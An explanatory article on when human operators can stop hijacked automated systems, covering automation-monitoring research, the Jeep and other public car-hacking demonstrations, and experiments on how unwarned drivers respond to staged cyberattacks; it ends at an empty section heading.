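# When a Human Operator Can Stop a Compromised Autonomous System

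## What has to happen for a human to stop a hijacked system?

Human override of a hijacked system happens when a person stops, or takes back control of, a machine or program that an attacker has turned against its owner. These systems run with little moment-to-moment steering by people. They include cars with driver assistance, drones, ships and aircraft on autopilot, computer-controlled power grids and waterworks and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks using software tools. Designers usually count on a person in the driver's seat, on the bridge, in a control room or at a laptop to step in when the automation goes wrong.

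Two fields have studied that job. Since the 1940s, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined how well people monitor automatic equipment and take over when it fails. Computer security researchers took up the question later and added an attacker, who can choose when to act, hide the signs of trouble and sometimes disable the controls the operator would use.

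### Terms

The *operator* is the person responsible for supervising the system and stepping in, such as the captain of a ship on autopilot or a remote drone pilot. A *compromised system* is a machine or program that an attacker can make act against its owner's wishes. The attacker may send it commands or feed it false inputs, so a drone that steers by fake satellite signals counts even if nobody has altered its software. An *override* is an operator's action that takes control from the automation or stops it, such as pressing the brake pedal while cruise control is on.

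Three more terms describe what an attack does to the operator's connection with the machine. All three have close equivalents in the catalogue of attack techniques against industrial plants kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. In *loss of view*, the operator no longer receives information about the system. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020, since updated) includes a 2026 case in which attackers changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers at US water utilities, so staff could no longer monitor equipment such as a water tower. In a *false view*, the operator receives information that looks normal but that the attacker has altered. The example in MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) is Stuxnet, a malicious program that replayed process data to plant operators to hide what it was doing. In *loss of control*, the operator's commands no longer take effect, as when attackers switched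 off Ukrainian substations in 2015 and control-room staff lost the use of their own consoles. MITRE uses "loss of control" only for a condition that outlasts the attacker's interference and calls the temporary kind "denial of control", but the two look the same to the operator during the attack.

An attack can cause any one of these without the others. A plant whose screens have gone dark may still be running normally. A false view is often more dangerous, because an operator with a dark screen knows that something is wrong, while MITRE warns that operators who trust altered readings may issue commands that cause a failure. It advises checking the main data against a separate line of communication. Such a line is one form of *independent channel*, which is a source of information, or a means of stopping the system, that the attacker cannot alter through the compromised part.

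### From the first cue to a working override

Suppose an attacker makes a car accelerate on a motorway. The driver can prevent a crash only if several things happen in turn. A cue has to reach the driver, perhaps a surge, a rising engine note or a number on the dashboard. The driver has to notice it and judge that something is wrong enough to act on, even though a quirk of the cruise control would be an easy explanation. The driver then has to choose an action that helps, such as braking rather than restarting the navigation screen. The brakes have to work, and all of this has to happen before the car hits something.

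The driver does not have to know the car is under attack. A driver who pulls over because a sensor seems broken protects the car just as well as one who pulls over because they suspect a hacker. The cause matters when a fault and an attack need different responses. An operator who assumes the problem is a fault may switch to a backup that the attacker also controls, or carry on once the symptom disappears, even though the attacker could return.

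The chance of a successful override is a product with one factor for each link:

P(stop) = P(C) × P(N | C) × P(J | C, N) × P(A | C, N, J) × P(E | C, N, J, A)

Here C means that a cue reaches the operator, N that the operator notices it, J that the operator judges it serious enough to act on, A that the operator chooses a useful action, and E that the action takes effect before the harm occurs. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(N | C) is the chance that the operator notices a cue given that one has reached them.

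As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of success is 0.9 for the cue, 0.6 for noticing, 0.7 for judging, 0.8 for choosing and 0.7 for the effect. The product is about 0.21, so the defence fails about four times in five even though each link works more often than not. Five links at 0.9 each would give only 0.59, and an overall chance of 0.95 would need about 0.99 at every link. Training that raised noticing from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the overall chance from 0.21 to about 0.32. If the attacker has cut the controls, the last factor is zero and the same training makes no difference.

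Averages from unrelated studies can't supply the factors, because each factor applies only to the people and situations that got through the earlier links. For example, operators who notice a faint cue are probably more skilled or more suspicious than those who miss it, and may well judge it better too. The formula also covers only one attempt, while a colleague in the same room or a second cue a minute later provides another chance to stop the system.

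In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted how many people reached each step of a comparable chain. They had 36 volunteers write short Python programs with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the supplied automatic checks did not catch, so the agent's work looked finished. There was no attacker, and the volunteers had been told only that the checks covered basic functions. The study produced 71 usable tasks with a planted defect.

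| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a hidden defect | 71 | |
| Person checked beyond the required test | 65 | 92% |
| Person checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Person recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Person fixed it | 26 | 87% |

The product of the shares is 0.37, and the volunteers fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71. Almost everyone did some overseeing, but most of the defects still got through. The biggest loss came when people checked something but not something relevant. In 23 tasks, they reran the example they already had or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work. They mostly did not realize they had failed. Dissanayake and colleagues had confidence ratings for 43 of the missed defects, and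 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Where the losses occurred is more interesting than the overall success rate, which should not be generalized far because it ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another.

### The security field's version

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) describes this chain for computer security. It adapts a model from research on warnings, in which a message passes through several stages in the receiver's mind before it changes what the receiver does. The message may be a warning, notice, status indicator, piece of training or policy. The person has to notice the message and keep paying attention to it, understand it, know what to do about it, remember that later, and recognise when it applies. The person's knowledge, beliefs and motives also affect the outcome.

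She added two components that the older model lacked. One is capability, because organisations ask people to do things they can't, such as memorise random strings of characters. The other is interference, because an attacker may block or forge a security message. Her questions for designers closely match the links of the chain.

| Link | Question, after Cranor | How an attack can break the link |
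|---|---|---|
| A cue arrives | Will anything interfere with delivery? | Loss of view or a false view |
| The operator notices | Does the person see it, and attend for long enough? | The cue resembles routine operation |
| The operator judges | Does the person understand it and believe it? | An innocent explanation is at hand |
| The operator chooses | Does the person know what to do, and is the person able to do it? | The only written procedure is for faults |
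| The action works in time | Can the person complete the action and tell whether it worked? | Loss of control, or a false view of the result |

For the last row, Cranor borrowed two ideas from the design theorist Don Norman. A *gulf of execution* is the gap between what a person wants to do and the ways the system lets them do it. For example, a user may know that the anti-virus software is out of date but be unable to find the menu item that updates it. A *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of telling whether an action worked. Hijacking can make this second gulf much wider. An operator may order a valve to close and see "closed" on the screen while the valve is still open.

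The framework has limits for this purpose. Cranor offered it as a checklist, deliberately left the relations between its parts vague, and called for further work to validate its usefulness. Much of it concerns ordinary computer users and on-screen warnings, whereas a hijacked machine often gives no warning, leaving its odd behaviour as the only cue. The framework also ends at the person's behaviour, but an operator can do everything right and still fail because an attacker holds the controls. Researchers have nonetheless applied it well beyond the office. *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) used it to frame an experiment with drivers on a real road.

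She advises designers to list every point at which security depends on a person, then automate the tasks that software would do better. For the remaining tasks, designers should look for ways people could fail and support them there. Her example of successful automation is anti-virus software that quarantines a file without prompting the user. It is less clear how automating most of the loop affects the people who remain in it.

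### Why it is hard to watch automation that works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) answered that question for industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, started with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them. Such a designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are to monitor the automation and to take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

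The operator's first duty is to check that the computer is doing its job well, even though the owner installed it because it does that job better than the operator. When the computer processes more information than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not know enough to do so. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

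Operators also have difficulty paying attention. *Vigilance decline* means that a watcher's detection rate falls as the watch goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with people who watched a pointer step round a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. From such studies Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

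*Complacency*, in this literature, means that people check automation less than they should because they assume that all is well. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) measured it with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Each person kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the only sign of the fault, a wandering pointer. The experimenters told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

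For half the participants, the computer performed at a constant level, catching either 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. People with the variable computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant computer stayed at a low level. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The people who had used the constant computer improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

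Both groups had monitored well by hand, so lack of ability does not explain the gap. Within the range tested, the quality of the automation does not explain it either, because people monitored as poorly when the automation was a steady 56% reliable as when it was a steady 87.5% reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the same would happen with automation that was right more than 99% of the time, which is closer to the real case, but they did not test it.

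However, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This kind of complacency therefore depends largely on where busy people put their attention. The result probably doesn't contradict the half-hour limit, because even the most reliable automation in the 1992 simulator missed two faults every ten minutes, and an operator on a night shift in a well-run plant sees far fewer failures than that. The experiment is also not a reason to make machines less reliable. Bainbridge had already considered deliberately raising the rate of computer failure and rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the computer.

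*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without checking it enough. Unlike a complacent operator, who does not look at the gauge, an operator with automation bias may look, see a conflict and still trust the machine. One volunteer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the program was correct, although the instructions had explained that passing did not guarantee correctness. Seeing a failure made people less trusting, perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work had come in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at most.

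Hijackings are also rare, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if looking for it is their whole job. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made this *low-prevalence effect* famous, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* found that clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers at a prevalence of 1% that they found at 50%, though prevalence wasn't the only difference, since the rare cases were mixed into real work and the common ones were part of an obvious experiment. Airport screeners and drivers also show the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn.

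Earlier researchers attributed the misses mainly to a shift in judgement, in which people who rarely find a target become more willing to answer "nothing there". Eye tracking later showed that they also often fail to look at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute much of the problem to boredom. Their 60 participants searched for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays, of which either 142 or 710 contained the T. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering was associated with most of the extra misses in the rare-target group. This evidence is correlational because the experimenters controlled how rare the target was but not whether participants' minds wandered. If the explanation is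 right, giving operators something to do will help more than telling them to be more suspicious.

An operator may never meet an attack in a whole career, which is a far lower rate than 1%. These experiments hid a small target among similar objects, so the findings apply best to attacks whose only trace is a reading that is slightly off. A car that brakes by itself is more conspicuous, so the rarity of attacks does not mean that operators will miss nearly all of them.

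### Taking over, and how long it takes

Automation also weakens an operator's ability to respond after noticing a problem. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and size of corrections. A once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect, make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or his own corrections caused the oscillation. He is also likely to be taking over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average. Knowledge of the plant fades without use too. The first operators to monitor automated plants relied on their experience of running them by hand, which their successors would not have.

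Operators also need to understand what the process is doing now. In manually controlled plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that understanding. An operator who must act immediately on a process the computer has been running has only minimal information to go on.

All this makes the clock a condition of its own:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

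The available time starts when the attack begins to push the system towards harm, which may be well before any cue appears. The time to act includes the machine's own response time, and a large ship responds slowly to its rudder. In an invented example, an operator needs 20 seconds to notice, 15 to decide and 5 to act, or 40 in total. That is fast enough if a tank will overflow in ten minutes, but not if a car will leave the road in three seconds. Good automation can also leave the operator less time, because a controller that keeps correcting for a developing problem hides the trend until it is too late to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", whereas an attacker who can show the operator a false view wants the failure to stay hidden.

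Which actions are useful depends on whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave it without further harm, such as a parked car or a closed valve. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. Bainbridge thought the machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and inexpensive. She thought manual shutdown workable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault or an attack that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as drills.

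Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in failures that run their course within a few seconds. In her view, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She was writing about faults, but when the cause is an attacker, the automatic response also has to run on an independent channel, because the attacker can switch off a shutdown routine inside the compromised computer.

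## Could the driver still control the car in public hacking demonstrations?

In hacking demonstrations since 2010, drivers could still use some controls but not others. Researchers ran these tests on ordinary production cars, usually with one of themselves or a willing journalist at the wheel. One driver lost the use of his accelerator at 70 mph but could still steer, and in a separate test he lost his brakes while parking. Most people assume that the brake pedal is an independent channel that slows the car whatever its computers are doing, and the second test showed that this is not always true.

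### What lies between the driver and the wheels

A control has a *mechanical link* when the driver's force moves the part being controlled, through a rod, a cable or fluid in a pipe. A *computer-mediated* control only sends a signal to a computer, which then operates the engine, gearbox or brakes. Most cars have both kinds. The arrangement below is typical of the cars in the best-known demonstrations, though individual models differ.

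| Control | Usual link to the machinery | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Fluid carries the force to the brakes | Release or add pressure at each wheel |
| Steering wheel | A steel column runs to the steering gear | Add turning force with an electric motor |
| Accelerator | An electrical signal | Set the engine's power regardless of the pedal |
| Gear selector | A cable, or an electrical signal | Engage or disengage the drive, if the link is electrical |
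| Parking brake | A lever and cable, or a switch | Apply or release the brake, if there is a switch |
| Ignition | A key that cuts the power, or a button | Delay or block the shutdown, if there is a button |

A mechanical link helps the driver less than one might expect, and how much it helps depends on whether the computer can cancel the driver's force or only add its own. Anti-lock brakes have computer-controlled valves in the pipes between the pedal and the wheels, which ease the pressure when a wheel is about to skid. An attacker who commands those valves can ease the pressure when the driver most needs it. The steering column still connects the driver's hands to the road wheels, so a driver who is strong enough and ready for it can push back against the steering motor.

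Driver assistance has given computers more control over the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) explain that steering became open to attack because automatic parking and lane keeping required it to accept commands from a computer. The Jeep they studied also had cruise control that could bring it to a complete stop, and a collision system that could brake when a driver looking at a phone did not. Valasek and Miller believe such features make driving safer, but a car that can brake on its own can also do so when the driver doesn't want it to.

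### The university tests of 2010 and 2011

Researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego tested two cars of the same make and model, new to the US market in 2009. In road tests they disengaged the brakes completely while the car was moving, "making it difficult for the driver to stop", according to their summary, reproduced in the blog post *On balance, maybe I’ll take the bike*. They also forced the brakes on, which threw the driver forward and stopped the car suddenly. According to Scientific American, they could also brake individual wheels and stop the engine, regardless of what the driver did.

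A driver without brakes has to rely on controls the attacker has not reached, perhaps a lower gear or a cable-operated parking brake. The team could also make the speedometer show a false speed. A false display matters less in a car than in a control room because the driver can look out of the window. Few drivers could tell 60 mph from 70 by looking outside, but they would notice failed brakes without any instrument.

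Critics replied that anyone with that much physical access to a car could cut a cable. This was a fair point about how likely an attack was, but a cut cable can't slam the brakes on mid-journey. In 2011 the same groups answered the objection more directly by producing the effects from a distance.

The researchers declined to name the carmaker, General Motors, which took five years to issue a fix for its millions of vulnerable vehicles, according to an article that the University of Washington (2015) quoted. During those years, drivers could defend themselves only by coping with an attack, and owners had no reason to think about having to do so.

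### The Prius, the Escape and the lawnmower

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, next bought a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape with a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. KALW's *With Smarter Cars, The Doors Are Open To Hacking Dangers* (2013) reports that from inside the Prius they jerked the steering wheel at high speed, made the car accelerate or brake, and set off the system that tightens the seat belts before a crash. From inside the Escape they could turn the wheel or disable the brakes, but only when the car was moving slowly.

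Miller once forgot that the brake attack was still running on the Escape, drove it into his garage and crushed his lawnmower. He understood the failure better than almost any other driver could have, and at that speed it should have been about as easy to manage as a brake failure can be, but he wasn't thinking about it. One accident proves little, but it is the nearest thing in these demonstrations to a test of a driver who did not expect an attack.

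Toyota and Ford said they took the research seriously but remained convinced that their cars were safe, since a driver would notice somebody wiring a computer into the car. The companies were relying on the driver being warned before the attack, but a remote attack would remove that warning.

### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015 Andy Greenberg, a senior writer at *Wired*, drove a 2014 Jeep Cherokee along a highway in St. Louis at 70 mph while Miller and Valasek interfered with it from miles away. According to the public broadcaster GBH (2015), cold air first blasted from the vents, then the radio changed station and played hip-hop at full volume, and turning its knobs did nothing. The wipers came on and washer fluid obscured his view. Then the accelerator stopped working. When Greenberg pressed the pedal, the engine speed climbed, but the Jeep lost half its speed and slowed to a crawl.

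PBS News Hour, which interviewed Greenberg, reported that the researchers had killed the engine. The climbing engine speed fits Greenberg's own account better, in which they cut the transmission. The engine still responded when he pressed the pedal, but its power did not reach the wheels, which must have been confusing.

Greenberg could still steer, and neither account mentions a brake failure on the highway. But the Jeep lost propulsion at the start of a long overpass with no shoulder, so stopping there would have left it in a live traffic lane, which is not a safe state. He could see an 18-wheel truck approaching in his mirror. He rolled the Jeep down an exit ramp and regained full control by turning the ignition off and on.

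Restarting the car gave the driver a simple way to regain control, but it may not work as well against someone who means harm. Miller and Valasek wanted their driver to recover, whereas an attacker could interfere again as soon as the car restarted. Switching off a moving car also removes power assistance for steering and braking, so it is a poor first response at 70 mph.

In another part of the demonstration, the researchers disabled the Jeep's brakes as Greenberg was parking in front of a ditch. They could also take over the steering, but only at low speed and in reverse. The brake attack also worked only at low speed, so a crash caused by either attack would have been slower than one on the highway. At highway speed, Greenberg lost propulsion but could still steer, which gave him time to think.

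Greenberg had agreed to the test, and Miller had told him not to panic whatever happened. But the researchers had told him to drive onto the highway without saying what they would do, and he told PBS that losing the transmission shocked him. He described the "unique kind of anxiety" of finding that somebody else could control the pedals and wheel he had trusted for years. *Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) called the drive a stunt. Greenberg conceded that everyone involved might have chosen a closed course had they known how the test would go, and that the researchers had not known the road would lack a shoulder.

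### What the recall fixed

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days. The company had learned of the weakness in January 2014, some 18 months earlier, according to the chronology that its American subsidiary, FCA US (2015), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. On 23 July 2015 the mobile network operator blocked the known long-range route into the cars, and owners did not have to do anything. The company maintained that the weakness was not a legal "defect" and made the recall at the regulator's request.

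Owners still needed a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,058,533 updated vehicles by April 2016, about 75% of the total, and 1,397,612 by July 2017, or 98.6%. The recall took almost two years to reach that level, and the network block protected drivers far sooner than any repair that depended on each owner could have.

Both measures kept attackers out, but neither gave the driver another way to stop the car if someone got in anyway. That might matter, because in 2016 Miller and Valasek made the same Jeep's steering turn sharply while it was speeding down a country road. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) reports that one turn left skid marks and another put the Jeep in a ditch beside a cornfield. Miller and Valasek could also make the car speed up or brake hard. A year earlier, its safety systems had blocked such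 steering and braking commands above 5 mph.

That 5 mph limit, a software restriction, had been the driver's main protection. Once the researchers bypassed it, the driver had far less time to respond. A car at 70 mph covers 31 metres a second, so a sharp turn can take it off the road before a surprised driver has tightened their grip, even though the steering column is intact. By contrast, cutting the transmission at the same speed leaves the driver many seconds to steer and brake.

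This time Miller and Valasek had to be in the car, according to Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016). Fiat Chrysler argued that its earlier fixes ruled out a remote version, but the researchers disputed this. Both sides agreed that the work had taken a great deal of time and skill, and the researchers said the average person need not worry about it.

### Driving, unlocking and tracking

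Much of what the press has since called car hacking does not involve a moving car. DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, reports a weakness that lets a stranger unlock models from Honda, Toyota, Jeep and others. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* covers another, since patched, that also let a stranger start the engine. These are serious problems for owners, but usually nobody is at the wheel to override the attack.

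In January 2026, hackers attacked Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms, and some owners could not unlock or start their cars with the phone app, according to *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, a BBC report in Portuguese (McManus, 2026). This was a real attack, not a demonstration, and the owners lost control of their cars without warning. But a car that will not start is already in a safe state, even if its owner is stranded.

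Tracking and eavesdropping don't affect the driver's controls either. Tamás Pentz of PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian consultancy that tests cars, told McManus that spying frightened him most, because an attacker can learn a car's routes and how many people are in it. He also mentioned changing the navigation route. Rerouting is closer to giving the driver a false view than to taking away control, because a driver who follows a false route can still steer and brake but may end up somewhere the attacker chose.

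Headlines don't distinguish between these cases. "Took control", in the title of Carscoops' *A Hacker Took Control Of A BYD For TV* (2026), could refer to anything from the wipers to the steering, and whether the driver can do anything about it depends on which system the hacker controls.

The more dangerous kind of access is still possible. In one study, PCA showed that an attacker could sometimes get from a car's information and entertainment system to critical functions such as steering. Pentz said the outcome depends on how well the carmaker has separated these systems from each other, and that complete separation is impossible because features such as parking assistance need both the screen and the ability to move the car. Valasek and Miller had described the same trade-off eleven years earlier.

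Newer designs may not settle the question either. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven new flaws in the coming standards for communication between a car's computers. These flaws could let attackers take over driver-assistance functions, and the core rules of the new standard also keep every known weakness of the older versions. University of Gothenburg researchers warn in *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* that the weak points have moved from the car's own systems to the apps and cloud services around it. Such findings have mostly led to software patches, as with the recall. A patch makes an attack less likely but doesn't help the driver if one succeeds.

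### How much the demonstrations prove

These tests are good evidence about the last link of the override chain, whether the driver's action takes effect, because a disabled pedal does nothing whether or not the driver expected the attack. They are poor evidence about whether drivers would notice and judge an attack, because almost every driver knew that a test was under way, and some had built the attack themselves. Experiments with unwarned drivers are better evidence about noticing and judging.

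The demonstrations also used atypical cars. Valasek and Miller surveyed the designs of many vehicles and chose the Jeep because it was one of three that seemed to combine the most entry points for an attacker with simple internal networks and many computer-controlled features. The researchers decided when each attack began and ended and had strong reasons to avoid a serious crash, so the good outcomes do not show that a driver would survive a hostile attack.

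A confirmed malicious takeover of a moving car would be better evidence, but the public record seems to contain none. As of July 2015, FCA US knew of no real-world incident. Pentz told McManus in December 2026 that there were still no recorded attacks of this kind, either because criminals lack the technical means or because such attacks bring little profit. In a 2026 survey of automotive software developers, 83% predicted that cars were likely to become significant targets within three years.

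The lack of recorded attacks suggests that they are rare, but drivers might not recognise one. A driver who does not suspect hacking will probably report a brief brake failure that leaves no damage as a fault. NHTSA looked into 30 complaints from people who did suspect hacking and could not confirm that hackers had caused any of the problems, according to the Associated Press' *Feds* (2016). Of those complaints, 26 came in after the press had covered the Jeep hack, and most concerned systems that do not control the car.

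## Do drivers recognise an attack that nobody warned them about?

In experiments, most unwarned drivers noticed that something was wrong with the vehicle, but many kept driving, and there is little evidence that they realised they were under attack. Unlike the journalist in the hacked Jeep, these volunteers mostly did not know what the experiment was about. The few who had a three-step written procedure did far better, and all of them stopped.

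### A false emergency on a truck's dashboard

Lanigan ran his experiment on a public road near Fort Collins, Colorado. Between May and September 2024, 50 volunteers aged 19 to 69 drove a 2014 Kenworth truck, similar to the larger moving trucks people can rent on an ordinary licence. He told them he was studying how to identify drivers from their driving style. People who had never driven a heavy vehicle practised first, usually for 15 to 60 minutes.

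A researcher in the passenger seat secretly triggered the attack about halfway through a 20-mile route, on a quiet road with a shoulder and a 40 mph limit. The speedometer and engine-speed needles dropped to zero, all the warning lights came on, including a red one that meant the driver should stop, and an alarm beeped twice a second. The steering, brakes and engine still worked normally. The attack lasted 60 seconds unless the driver pulled over and stopped first. The false display was conspicuous because the truck was plainly moving while the speedometer read zero.

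Lanigan told one group of drivers nothing about an attack. He warned another group that an attack was possible and asked them to respond as they normally would. He gave the last group the same warning and a procedure, on paper and on a slide, that told them to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over. Just over a third of each group were professionals, who either drove regularly on a commercial licence and had experience of heavy vehicles, or were firefighters who trained on fire engines.

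| Group | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Mean distance, ordinary drivers | Professionals who stopped | Mean distance, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 1 of 11 (9%) | 828 m | 5 of 6 (83%) | 520 m |
| Warned | 3 of 10 (30%) | 674 m | 6 of 6 (100%) | 312 m |
| Warned, with procedure | 10 of 10 (100%) | 224 m | 7 of 7 (100%) | 254 m |

The distances are measured from the start of the attack until the driver stopped or the minute ended. The uninformed ordinary drivers therefore averaged at least 31 mph while the speedometer was not working and the dashboard was full of warning lights. Lanigan had expected almost everyone in each group to stop.

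He also timed how long drivers took to lift their foot completely off the accelerator. The mean was 30.29 seconds for the uninformed group, 16.12 for the warned group and 7.53 for the group with the procedure. At a steady 40 mph, or 17.9 metres a second, a truck covers 542, 288 and 135 metres in those times.

Lanigan entered 60 seconds for anyone who never fully released the pedal, even if they eased off it, so these means do not describe a typical driver. If half of a group reacted after one second and the other half never did, the mean would be 30.5 seconds. The number of drivers who stopped is easier to interpret.

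The difference in stopping between the uninformed group and the group with the procedure is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The effect of a warning alone is less certain. Only two more ordinary drivers stopped when warned, and neither this increase nor the faster reaction was statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.07). The journal article on the same experiment, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, concludes that "awareness alone is insufficient". Seven of the ten warned ordinary drivers kept going, which supports that conclusion, but a larger experiment might find that a warning helps.

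The percentages are rough. The standard 95% confidence interval is from under 1% to 41% for one stop out of 11, and from 69% to 100% for ten out of ten. Lanigan filled the uninformed group first, so that its members would not hear about the attack, and randomised people only between the other two groups. The groups had similar scores on questionnaires about risk-taking and bad driving habits, so the incomplete randomisation probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

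A more serious reservation about the 100% figure is that a researcher had told these drivers what to do in an attack shortly before they set off. The result shows that people can follow three simple steps under mild stress, but it is much weaker evidence of how a driver would respond after reading the same steps in a leaflet two years earlier.

### A stop may only mean that the driver saw a fault

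Of the professional drivers who had not been warned, 83% stopped, but some of them may have thought the truck had broken down. Stopping was the right response in either case. Lanigan does not report how many drivers suspected an attack, so the 83% figure does not measure how many recognised one.

Lanigan frames the problem with *signal detection theory*, which distinguishes *sensitivity*, or how well a person can tell attacks from harmless glitches, from the *criterion*, or how much evidence a person needs before calling something an attack. A warning might change either one. For example, a forewarned driver may lower the criterion and blame a hacker for a check-engine light when the truck is only overdue for maintenance.

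To tell whether drivers recognise an attack or just stop for anything unusual, a researcher has to count false alarms as well as successes. Lanigan staged only an attack, with no harmless fault for comparison, so a driver who pulled over for every odd light would have had a perfect score. Outside the experiment, that driver would stop far more often for faults than for attacks, because faults are much more common, and stopping beside a busy road carries its own risk.

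The scoring could also be too harsh. A driver who planned to stop somewhere better after 70 seconds counted as a failure, and the symptoms had disappeared by then. Some drivers may have taken comfort from the researcher sitting calmly beside them, even though Lanigan had asked them to drive as if nobody were there.

### Noticing and carrying on

*Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) measured noticing and stopping separately. Twenty people aged 21 to 48 used a simulator at Colorado State University. The simulated car steered and kept its speed by itself, and the participants knew they had to supervise it and take over if necessary. They did not know that the study was about attacks. Each completed four drives in random order, with a different attack near the end of each, and then answered a multiple-choice question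 about what unusual thing had happened.

| Attack | Noticed (of 20) | Stopped (of 20) | Noticed but did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright light blinds the car's sensors and hides the road | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| Stickers on a stop sign keep the car from recognising it | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| The instrument panel repeatedly goes black | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Traffic lights flip between red and green every two seconds | 19 | 14 | 6 |

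People noticed the attack in 72 of the 80 drives but carried on without taking over in 40 of those 72. Most failures to take over therefore came after the driver had noticed a problem and had to judge whether it was serious and choose what to do. A blank panel has no obvious consequence, and Aliebrahimi concludes that drivers are more likely to take over when they know what could go wrong, as when a car is about to run a red light.

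Continuing to drive with a blank panel was arguably reasonable, because the car was still driving normally. Aliebrahimi scored stopping as the safest response, reasoning that nobody should keep driving a compromised car. Seven of the 20 drivers also did not stop in the bright-light drive, which is harder to defend because the car was programmed to hit a pedestrian about 30 seconds into the attack unless the driver stopped it.

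The figures for noticing are probably somewhat high. The questions listed the right answer among the options, which could have prompted people who had only half noticed, and after one strange drive they may have looked out for another. Stopping is also ambiguous in the two attacks on signs and signals, because a driver who brakes for a red light is just obeying it. Still, the results are close to Lanigan's when only the instrument panel went blank. None of Aliebrahimi's 20 drivers stopped, and only one of Lanigan's 11 uninformed ordinary drivers did.

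One reason drivers may misjudge an attack is that they think attacks are unlikely, so they look for a fault first. In an earlier study, from 2019, Fangda Zhang and colleagues put ten people in a simulated self-driving car and staged a horn sounding with no other vehicle around, a check-engine alert and a loss of control. According to Aliebrahimi, even participants who were aware of what was happening could misjudge it. They knew very little about attacks on vehicles and thought their own car was unlikely to be attacked. Ten people are too few to estimate how often drivers misjudge an attack.

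In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes* (2022), some of the 37 people riding in a simulated automated car ignored ransomware, a program that locks up data and demands payment, even though it appeared on the centre screen. Participants generally worried more about the automated driving and road safety than about their personal data, so they understood that a problem on the screen might affect the driving. However, only attackers who want money have a reason to display a notice.

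### What training and warnings improved

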